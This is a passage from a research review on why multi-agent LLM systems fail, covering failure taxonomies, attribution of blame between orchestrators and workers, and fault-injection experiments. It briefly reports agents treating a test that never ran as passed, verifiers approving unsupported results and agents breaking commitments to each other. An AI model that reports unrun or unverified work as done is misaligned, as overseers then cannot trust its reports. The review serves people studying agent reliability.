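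The mix of frameworks also limits what the failure shares show about orchestrated systems. AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which developers had fixed much of the division of labour in advance, supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces. AG2's runs were mostly conversations about maths problems, MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next in a fixed order, and ChatDev moves through set phases of design, coding and testing. The frameworks closest to an orchestrator that writes its own plan (HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus) supplied the other 285. A different mix would have produced different shares, since on the same programming tasks MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

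### Miscommunication in plain language

Cemri and colleagues observe that protocols such as MCP and A2A improve communication by standardizing message formats, but that the misalignment failures occurred even when agents within the same framework wrote to each other in natural language. A common format would not have helped these agents much.

The planner in HyperAgent, a software-engineering framework, already sends workers messages in a standard format, with one field for context and one for the request. In one run, the worker that searches the code found the cause of a bug and worked out a fix, but reported only the relevant file and function. The planner then set out to investigate what the worker had already found. Heng classes this kind of omission as a failure of protocol. In another run, the worker that executes code noted that its output was "just an example", but the planner thanked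 it for running the test and treated the test as passed, although it had never run. This mistake is a latent fault.

The paper attributes such failures to agents' poor sense of what other agents need to know. The 0.85% share for information withholding understates the problem, because the annotators classified the unreported bug fix as a reasoning-action mismatch.

### Failure modes in successful runs

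A run can succeed despite containing a failure mode. Cemri and colleagues had o1 label the failure modes in ChatDev and MetaGPT runs without telling it which runs had succeeded. Incorrect verification appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed runs. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was more common in successful runs (33%) than in failed runs (17%).

The samples are very small. The percentages fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT, so MetaGPT's 33% and 17% are four of 12 successful runs and three of 18 failed ones. The study describes some modes as more "fatal" than others because they appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, but this is based on four runs for agents that didn't know when to stop and two for information withholding.

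Larger samples support the general finding. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps misreading the problem despite a correction. This appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Persistent wrong framing resembles a wrong plan, but a debate is not an orchestrated system, and the models were open-weight, some of them very small.

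Some of the MAST researchers found a similar overlap in a follow-up paper, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). In 85 runs of a coding agent, passing runs had a median of three failure types and failing runs had a median of four. When the researchers picked the attempt with the fewest failure types for each task, 67% of the picks were successes, compared with 58% for a random pick.

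### What newer traces add

Some of MAST's failure modes are less common with stronger models. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST's list to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses IT outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash (the strongest of the three models), 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini-3-Flash never lost its conversation history, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 24% of runs.

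Verification improved less. For the same three models, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures are 94% and 50%. These were single agents, so the results provide little evidence about coordination.

The best evidence on coordination among stronger models comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026). They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of programming requests that affect the same code. In contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions conflict, but a joint solution exists. Complementary pairs need a shared interface.

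| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator with both requests and two sub-agents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, each unaware of the other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% |

The researchers then read the failed runs. When one agent had both requests, 92% of failures were ordinary programming errors. When two agents worked in parallel on contradictory pairs, 58% of failures had two halves that each passed their own tests, but no combination of them passed the joint tests. Each agent in those runs did its assigned job correctly and the whole still failed, much as in the helmet run, except that here nobody had written a joint plan. The researchers did not annotate the orchestrator's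 failures, so it is unknown how many of those began with a bad division of the work.

*CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that agents often broke their commitments to each other. Mediratta and colleagues later saw agents try to keep their commitments and still fail, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

A planner and a worker can also disagree about the facts. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model set sub-goals in grid-based puzzle games and another chose the moves. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The planner and worker disagreed about the state of the game at least once in 85.0% of failed runs. The worker departed from its sub-goal in 31.1% of failed runs, and planning or execution was weak in only 8.4%.

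The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Even two copies of Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs, and at that rate a run with six independent handoffs would have an 84% chance of at least one disagreement. The label also doesn't show whether the planner misread the board, which would make the plan wrong, or the worker did, which would be a failed step.

The same paper has better evidence about wrong plans, from an experiment in which Li and colleagues gave workers impossible sub-goals. GPT-5.6 handed the sub-goal back to the planner in 0.4% of cases. When it also received the relevant facts about the board, that rose to 94.5%, which shows that a capable worker can reject a bad instruction if it has the facts that show the instruction is wrong.

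### Studies that look for wrong plans

Whether a trace study finds wrong plans depends a good deal on whether its list of failure types includes them. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that require combining several databases. One of their categories, "incorrect plan", covers plans that could not produce the right answer even if executed perfectly. In their example, an agent is asked for the average rating of books from a given decade, and it averages each book's average instead of the individual ratings.

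GPT-5 labelled 196 failed runs and attributed 31% of the wrong answers to incorrect plans and 57% to faulty implementation. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 42% and 44%. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 runs. The share attributed to incorrect plans is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from single agents, but the labelling used almost the same definition of plan correctness as the one used for the helmets. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, also found that model judges disagree on detailed failure labels.

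*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failures in business workflows into four types, none of which is a wrong plan. Each failed run gets one label, and "tool usage" accounts for 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's. These figures aren't evidence that the two models plan well, because a planning error would have to get one of the four labels.

In their 2026 follow-up, Cemri and colleagues argue that any fixed list has this problem. Their example is a programming agent that always takes the best-looking next step when the problem requires comparing combinations of steps. MAST has no specific label for this kind of wrong plan. When they generated separate lists from the traces of six kinds of task, two lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries.

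According to *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 63% of failure episodes collected from GitHub belong to types missing from the MAST failure taxonomy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that step repetition, conversation reset and loss of history depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three modes account for about a fifth of MAST's labels.

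### Whether better models would be enough

In the original study, Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full MAST". They compare agent teams to organisations that fail because of their structure, even though their people are capable. They also raised the success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by changing prompts and workflow while keeping the same model. This shows that design matters, but a better model might have produced the same gain.

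Their own data provide a more direct test. They ran two frameworks with CodeLlama-7B and with the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 100 times each. The table shows how many runs contained each failure mode.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, CodeLlama → Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Task derailment | 76 → 9 | 57 → 0 |
| Disobeying the task specification | 76 → 35 | 94 → 12 |
| Step repetition | 97 → 96 | 99 → 35 |
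| Unaware of termination conditions | 97 → 94 | 76 → 3 |
| No or incomplete verification | 67 → 16 | 55 → 51 |
| Premature termination | 25 → 1 | 26 → 47 |

The better model nearly eliminated derailment in both frameworks. But ChatDev still repeated steps and didn't stop when it should have, and MetaGPT still skipped checks and stopped early more often than before. The remaining failures depended on the framework, as the conjecture predicts. Both models are weak by current standards, so we can't tell from the table whether a much stronger model would have eliminated these failures too.

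The 2026 results support the same conclusion for missing information. Letting two Opus 4.8 agents see each other's requests raised the share of contradictory pairs they solved from 20% to 56%. A stronger model cannot satisfy a requirement it never receives, though it might use the message channel better and ask for the other request.

The evidence on wrong plans is thinner. The orchestrator with Opus 4.8, which had both requests, came within four points of the single agent on contradictory pairs and within nine on complementary pairs. With open-weight models, on a larger set of tasks, the average gaps were 14 and 13 points respectively. These results are consistent with stronger models losing less when they delegate, although the task sets differ. Ma and colleagues found that wrong plans were still common in single agents as recent as GPT-5.5. None of these 2026 studies reran MAST's seven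 frameworks with a current model, which would test the conjecture directly.

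## Studies that assign blame to the orchestrator or the workers

Labels such as "task derailment" describe what went wrong in a run but not which agent caused it. Reliable failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible, would show how many failures start with the orchestrator's plan and how many with a worker. So far, one team has blamed the orchestrator for 79% of the failures in one system, while another has found shares as low as 18%. Part of the gap may come from how each team defined responsibility.

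### Three ways to define the responsible step

Much of this research builds on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They imagine replacing one mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the responsible step is the earliest:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

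Here $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, $\tau$ is the run as it happened, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a similar rule that selects the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

The definition is less strict than it looks because it also corrects every action after step $t$. Correcting the first mistake should then make the run succeed, so the earliest decisive error is the first error. In practice, the annotators picked the mistake that seemed most serious, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective.

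*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the run still counts as recoverable, and that agent is to blame if it fails to catch it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier lets it through two steps later, the verifier is responsible.

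These rules give different answers for the helmets. Suppose someone adds a verifier to check the chosen supplier against the buyer's request, and the verifier wrongly approves supplier D.

| Rule | Original helmet run | Run with the added verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would save the run | Orchestrator, when it writes the plan | Orchestrator, when it writes the plan |
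| Step at which failure becomes inevitable | Orchestrator, when it names D | Verifier, when it approves D |
| Missed recovery by the agent responsible for checking | Orchestrator, when it writes the plan, since no other agent had the job of checking it | Verifier, when it approves D |

The plan is equally wrong in both runs, but a developer who applied either of the last two rules to the run with the verifier might fix the verifier and not the orchestrator.

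The choice of rule also affects which step is blamed in real runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude re-read 88 runs that Zhang and colleagues' experts had labelled and look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude chose the same step as the experts in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. It usually chose an earlier step because the plan or the list of assumed facts already contained the wrong assumption that the experts' chosen step relied on.

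A rule based on missed recovery could move the blame in the other direction. Of 95 failed runs in the same study, 68 contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and agents acted on it in only 7. In many of the others, an agent assigned to check the work could have caught the error. These counts are provisional because the researchers report a human check of Claude's labels only for the 11 runs with a later step.

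### Who&When and what its logs leave out

Zhang and colleagues also released Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which three experts marked the responsible agent and step. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of realistic questions that take several steps of searching and reasoning. Of the runs, 58 came from Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. The other 126 came from teams that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled for each question.

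The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, so the published data contain one answer per run and don't record the experts' uncertainty. In the Magentic-One runs, they blamed the web surfer more often than any other agent, including the orchestrator.

There is reason to doubt that result. Wang, Wen and colleagues found in the raw logs that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts had blamed the orchestrator in 4 of the 25 and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in 21. The web surfer may well have made mistakes before the rejection, but correcting them would have made the run succeed only if it also prevented the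 rejection, so it isn't clear that those mistakes were decisive.

The logs also omit what each agent had in its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. The omission makes it especially hard to tell a wrong plan from a failed step. For example, before blaming a worker for proposing an uncertified helmet, a reader has to know whether the worker's instructions included "EN 397".

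Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark that records every agent's input as well as its output. They included 220 failed runs: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from CaptainAgent teams and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use modules they treat as separate components. Three experts labelled the runs. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues report that the experts divided the runs among themselves in that round, but not how many runs the agreement scores cover.

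### The orchestrator's share

The highest estimates come from *Recognize Your Orchestrator*. In a preliminary study, the researchers built four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. They ran the systems on seven benchmarks and sorted the failures by hand, attributing planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and tool-use errors to the workers.

Workers were responsible for 32.4% of failures (32.3% in the paper's appendix), and the orchestrator for the rest. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that retrieves and combines documents, and lowest, at 63.8%, in a web-browsing system, where workers struggled with invalid image addresses and unexpected page content. If the overall figure is a plain average of the four systems, the orchestrator's share must be close to 64% in both of the others, one for research reports and one for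 coding. The paper does not report how many failures the researchers examined or how well the annotators agreed.

Many of these orchestrator failures may not have involved wrong plans. In the retrieval system, the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. Elsewhere, it lost track of what it had already done, so it repeated steps or stopped early. An orchestrator can make any of these mistakes while following a plan that would have worked.

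The researchers also explain why the orchestrator's share of the blame may look too high. An orchestrator can make up for some worker errors by rearranging the remaining tasks, but this gives it more to reason about and more chances to make mistakes.

Recovery also changes which runs enter a sample of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers make a serious error in 100 runs and the orchestrator makes one in 40 others. If the orchestrator rescues 80 of the 100, then 20 worker failures and 40 orchestrator failures remain. The orchestrator then accounts for 67% of the failures, although workers made serious errors in more than twice as many runs. The orchestrator has no agent above it to rescue runs from its own errors in the same way.

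Most of the paper is about a mathematical model of the orchestrator's uncertainty, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how well it plans. At each step, the orchestrator gives every worker $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being the right one to call next. The model tracks the entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is zero when the orchestrator is certain whom to call and highest when all workers seem equally likely. The helmet orchestrator could be certain at every step that a price lookup came next. Its entropy would be zero and its plan would still be wrong.

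Calling the right workers in the right order isn't enough to complete a task either. In the paper's main benchmark of 679 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet came closest to the ideal sequence of calls, with a score of 85 out of 100, but completed only 29% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81 and completed 44%.

Chen and colleagues attribute a much smaller share of failures to the orchestrator. In TraceElephant, orchestrators and planners account for 18% to 29%, and agents that browse the web or edit code account for roughly half. The type of system can't explain the whole gap, because both studies include Magentic-One's design. The definitions, tasks and models all differ, and nobody has labelled the same runs under both schemes. Chen and colleagues' figure deserves more weight, since they report their sample size and agreement scores and describe their labelling rules in detail.

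Failures in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent cluster in the early steps, which Chen and colleagues link to the initial planning and routing decisions. This doesn't fit neatly with the orchestrator's 29% share of the blame, which would probably be higher if early planning caused most of these failures. Perhaps many of the early mistakes were poor searches by the web surfer, or perhaps the experts blamed the first worker to act on a poor plan.

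### Automated attribution misses early failures

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models instead. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the responsible step, and it was right 14.2% of the time.

Chen and colleagues did better by giving GPT-4o the full record, the correct answer to the task and tools for looking through the run. It identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Step accuracy rose to 33.3% when the model could test possible mistakes. It proposed up to three, replayed the run to each one, steered the agent away from the mistake and examined the next three steps.

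Newer models are clearly better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on Who&When, where the CaptainAgent runs are short (about 9 steps) and the Magentic-One runs are longer:

| Model | Short runs: agent / step | Long runs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% / 51% | 57% / 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% / 52% | 68% / 36% |
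| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% / 43% | 68% / 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% / 46% | 79% / 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |

With GPT-4o, none of Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods had identified the failed step in more than 9% of the long runs. The samples are small, though, as the percentages fit 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The best score for identifying the step in long runs is therefore 11 out of 28.

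In some of the remaining errors, the model may be failing to use information it already has. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the responsible step from the internal activations of small open-weight models. For Qwen 7B on short runs, the classifier found 48% of the responsible steps, while the model's own answers identified at most 14%.

For plan failures, the judge's average accuracy matters less than where in the run it makes mistakes. Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One runs into thirds. Their judge found the responsible step 8% of the time when that step was in the first third, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. These runs average 29 model calls, so 8% is not far above guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a wrong decomposition or a bad initial assumption may not show until much later, while a late failure often leaves a visible contradiction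 or error nearby.

This can badly distort a count of causes. If 60 of 100 failures began in the first third of a run and 40 in the last, a judge with those accuracies would correctly locate about 5 of the early ones and 21 of the late ones. Early failures would make up 60% of all failures but only 19% of those the judge located. The 8% comes from GPT-4o, and Zheng and colleagues don't break their results down by phase, so it is unclear how much newer models have narrowed the difference between early and late accuracy.

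### A rule for planners and workers that go in circles

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide the blame when a planner and a worker get stuck in a loop. Its method, CHIEF, groups the repeated steps and compares the planner's instructions from one round to the next.

- **The planner is responsible** if it keeps giving essentially the same instruction despite repeated signs of failure. In their example, the planner needs information about version 2 of something. The web surfer discovers that version 1 is obsolete and returns a link to version 2, but the planner keeps ordering searches about version 1. The final answer rests on version 1 and is wrong.
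- **The worker is responsible** if the planner makes a sensible change, such as different tool settings, and the worker still returns bad results. In the example, the user needs self-service printing, available 24 hours a day in a particular area. The web surfer returns a place that isn't self-service. The planner notices and repeats all the conditions, and the web surfer ignores the same one again.

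The worker example does not quite fit the rule, because the planner repeated its conditions and did not really change its approach. A stricter reader could blame the planner for sending the same worker to do the same task again. In the planner example, the planner's first instruction was to look up version 2, but it failed to follow the evidence that came back, so this is not quite a wrong initial plan either.

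With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, CHIEF found the right agent in about 77% of Who&When's short runs and 78% of its long ones. It found the right step in about 52% of the short runs and 29% of the long ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test the loop rule separately, and the rule can't help with a case like the helmets, where no loop forms and no worker reports a problem.

### When experts disagree about the plan

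All these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each run has one correct label. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several reasonable labels. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they collected 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams. Three experienced AI engineers independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead.

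Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. One analyst in an example from In and colleagues thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start with code. They therefore blame different steps, although both read the log correctly.

A disagreement over whether to start with code or a search is about the plan, and the definition of plan correctness could settle some cases like it. If starting with code would have reached the answer with every step carried out as written, the plan was correct, even if an expert would have preferred a search. But someone would have to work that out for every run, and the log shows only the path the agents took.

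The 56.1% figure probably overstates how much experts disagree about the main cause of a failure, because three people can agree on the central mistake and each add a few different minor ones. Some differences may also be oversights, which the study could have estimated by having the same expert label a run twice. Chen and colleagues' experts, who had to name just one agent and one step under a shared rule, agreed reasonably well.

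### How many failures are plan failures

No attribution study directly measures the share of failures that a correct plan would have prevented. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) provides a related measure by sorting critical errors by the phase in which they occur. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, 14.8% of these errors occurred in planning, and almost all of those planning errors conflicted with the task. Another 60.7% occurred in reasoning, where the agent interprets what it has gathered so far.

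| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognize Your Orchestrator* | Failures blamed on the orchestrator | about 68% |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Runs with a fault in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule | 59% |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Runs whose first fault arose while an agent was planning, delegating or choosing an action | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | Failures blamed on an orchestrator or planner | 18–29% |
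| *TRAJDEBUG* | Critical errors in the planning phase | 15% |

Both figures from Wang, Wen and colleagues describe the same 95 runs. In another 14% of those runs, the first fault occurred during task setup, mostly because a CaptainAgent manager gave its team a garbled question or a different one. Whether these faults count as planning errors depends on the definition, and including them raises the share from 25% to 39%.

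The 8.4% that Li and colleagues attributed to weak planning or execution doesn't belong in this comparison. They used that label only for runs without a coordination failure, so the figure would exclude a run with both a poor plan and a disagreement about the facts.

The share of failures blamed on the orchestrator can understate or overstate the share caused by bad plans. It may be too low because annotators may blame a worker that faithfully carried out a bad plan, and too high because orchestrators also misread reports and stop too early. Ma and colleagues' "incorrect plan" category is closer to the right definition, but their estimates of 31% and 42% come from single agents.

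Plan failures may account for between a fifth and two fifths of failures in systems like these. This is a low-confidence estimate, and the share in a particular system could easily fall outside that range. The claim that most failures are the orchestrator's fault rests mainly on a study with no published sample size, and even that study does not show that most failures come from wrong plans.

A firmer estimate would require intervening in the runs. Researchers could give the same workers a corrected plan and see whether the run succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) tests individual guesses about the cause of a failure in roughly this way, but only on web research and maths problems, with GPT-4o and Qwen3. Researchers could also plant a fault, so that they know the cause before the run begins.

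## Experiments with injected faults and with correct communication

Experimenters who plant a fault don't have to infer the cause from a trace, and can compare the same tasks with and without the fault. They can also make sure that every message arrives, so that any remaining failures must have a cause other than lost messages. These experiments are less realistic because the tasks are often small and the researchers choose the faults, so they can't show how often each fault occurs in practice.

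### Correct information and a wrong answer

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents and had them solve 30 computing problems together, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. The agents had working channels (direct messages, broadcasts or shared files) but no appointed orchestrator, and they decided for themselves what to send and to whom. A run counted as a success only if every agent gave the full correct answer.

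Across 1,620 runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. These open-weight models are well behind today's best. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with 100, but the amount of data grew with the number of agents, so part of the drop is due to the larger tasks.

Liu and colleagues therefore also gave all the data to a single GPT-OSS-120B agent. On the hardest problems, where any agent may need data from any other, the single agent solved 80% of those sized for two agents, while pairs solved 41%. On those sized for ten agents, the single agent solved 60% and teams of ten solved 9%. The size of the gap for pairs is uncertain because the paper's results for GPT-OSS-120B pairs are inconsistent. Their average success rate is 34% in one table, but another table implies about 62%. The single agent averaged 89% on the same problems,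 so pairs did worse either way.

To find out what went wrong, Liu and colleagues classified a subset of the runs. Their percentages fit 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded:

- **Early submission (112 runs).** Agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. One submitted after contacting 28 of 100 agents.
- **No agreement (90 runs).** One team of 100 submitted 12 different answers.
- **Wrong calculation (86 runs).** The logs confirm that the agents had received all the data, but the answer was still wrong. In one run it was 619 instead of 620.

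A run can appear in more than one group. The 28.6% that the paper reports for wrong calculations is a share of all 301 runs, including the successes. Wrong calculations occurred in 58% of the 148 failed runs.

Those 86 runs are the clearest cases of correct communication followed by a wrong answer, but they aren't wrong plans. An agent that has every number but adds them incorrectly has failed at a step, as the helmet orchestrator would have if it had misread the lowest of eleven correct prices. Early submission is closer to a planning error because the agent misjudged what it needed to know before answering.

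Liu and colleagues also cite near misses as evidence that agents gather information but fail to combine it. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek's partial-credit score was 88%, while its success rate was 62%. This evidence is weaker, because an agent that is missing some of the data can also get close to the right answer.

Groups of models can go wrong even when they only have to choose among finished answers. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The models could read each other's answers, propose new ones and vote. Tian and colleagues call this orchestration, although no model divides up the task. At least one model was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the group's final answer was right on only 87.4%. The best single model scored 85.9%,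 not significantly different from the group.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 198 questions, which means the group got 16 questions wrong that at least one member had answered correctly. In 11 of these, only one of the four models was right. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole gap as correct work that orchestration discards. This overstates the loss, because perhaps no selector can reach the 95.5% ceiling.

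To reach it, a selector would have to pick the right answer every time any model had it, without seeing the answer key. Suppose four models know nothing about a question with four options and each guesses independently. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 68\%,$$

so about two thirds of such questions would count towards the ceiling. A selector that sees only the four guesses would be right 25% of the time. If the models always answered A, B, C and D respectively, the ceiling would be 100% and their answers would tell the selector nothing. Heng's theorem on missing information describes the same limit.

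Better voting could still recover some of the 16. When Tian and colleagues let the models see votes as they came in, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. The models were partly following each other, so their votes were less independent.

### When a central orchestrator helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of arrangements. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, an orchestrator with sub-agents, peers who debate, and a mixture of the last two. The 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark used the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

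| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator with sub-agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
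| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions divide naturally among sub-agents, since one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in PlanCraft, by contrast, is a short sequence: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft. The orchestrator still split it among three sub-agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. Only the crafting sub-agent was needed, and the extra messages used up the team's budget.

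The PlanCraft plan technically meets the definition of plan correctness, since carrying out all three parts would produce the item, but it needs more tokens than the system has. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is very small for a current agent, so the loss might be smaller with a larger budget.

Kim, Gu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In the table, the orchestrator brought no gain on any of the three benchmarks above 45%, but it also brought almost no gain or a loss on two of the three below. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

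The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, but the researchers can treat that interaction only as a directional pattern once they allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score by itself remains significant, which mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

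On BrowseComp-Plus, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents in all three model families. This is only one benchmark, but it is evidence against assuming that the orchestrator is always the weak point.

A central agent can also receive more than it can handle. In *Silo-Bench*, one agent often started collecting the other agents' data without being appointed. This worked well for finding a maximum, where each agent can send one number, but it lowered the success rate on problems like sorting, where the collecting agent had to process everyone's data. *OrchBench* (2026), which tests orchestration plans in simulation, found that the quality of a plan depends less on the number of agents than on preserving information between dependent tasks.

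### Faults that retries do not repair

Chen, Gu and colleagues injected faults into a chain of arithmetic in which each stage uses an earlier result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the stages, and the researchers introduced one of five faults through its prompt, with 30 runs for each fault. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan approval involving an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

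| Planted fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Corrupted context | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting outputs from sub-agents | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Premature action | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the tool failed, the model detected the failure and did the calculation by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it sometimes guessed the intended operation. The last three faults are latent, and the model never recovered from them. Retrying only delayed detection, because the fault was still in the prompt and the model reproduced the error.

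Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. Both always recovered from failed tool calls and never from corrupted context or premature action. Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs. It also recovered from ambiguous delegation in 10%, while Sonnet, a weaker model, recovered in 33% in the same test.

These experiments are small, and the whole project cost about $4 in model calls. One model performed every stage, so no separate agents could question each other. All the models came from Anthropic. The paper describes the five faults as MAST failure modes, but none of their names appears in MAST's list of 14.

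Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in a far larger study, *When Messages Go Wrong*, with more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks from web, programming and office benchmarks. They interfered with messages between agents and counted a failure as silent if the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble but failed later.

| What happened to the message | Silent share of failures |
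|---|---|
| Part of the content was missing | 76.2% |
| The meaning changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrived in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| A request to a worker never arrived | 2.3% |
| A worker's evidence never arrived, or missed its deadline | 0% |

The software can detect a missing message, but an incomplete message can have a valid format, so the next agent uses it. In one run, a message lost three required pieces of evidence, but the verifier accepted it. The final answer matched the expected one, and the run counted as a failure only because the task also required evidence. Some of the silent failures may therefore be correct answers without proper support.

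### How far an error spreads

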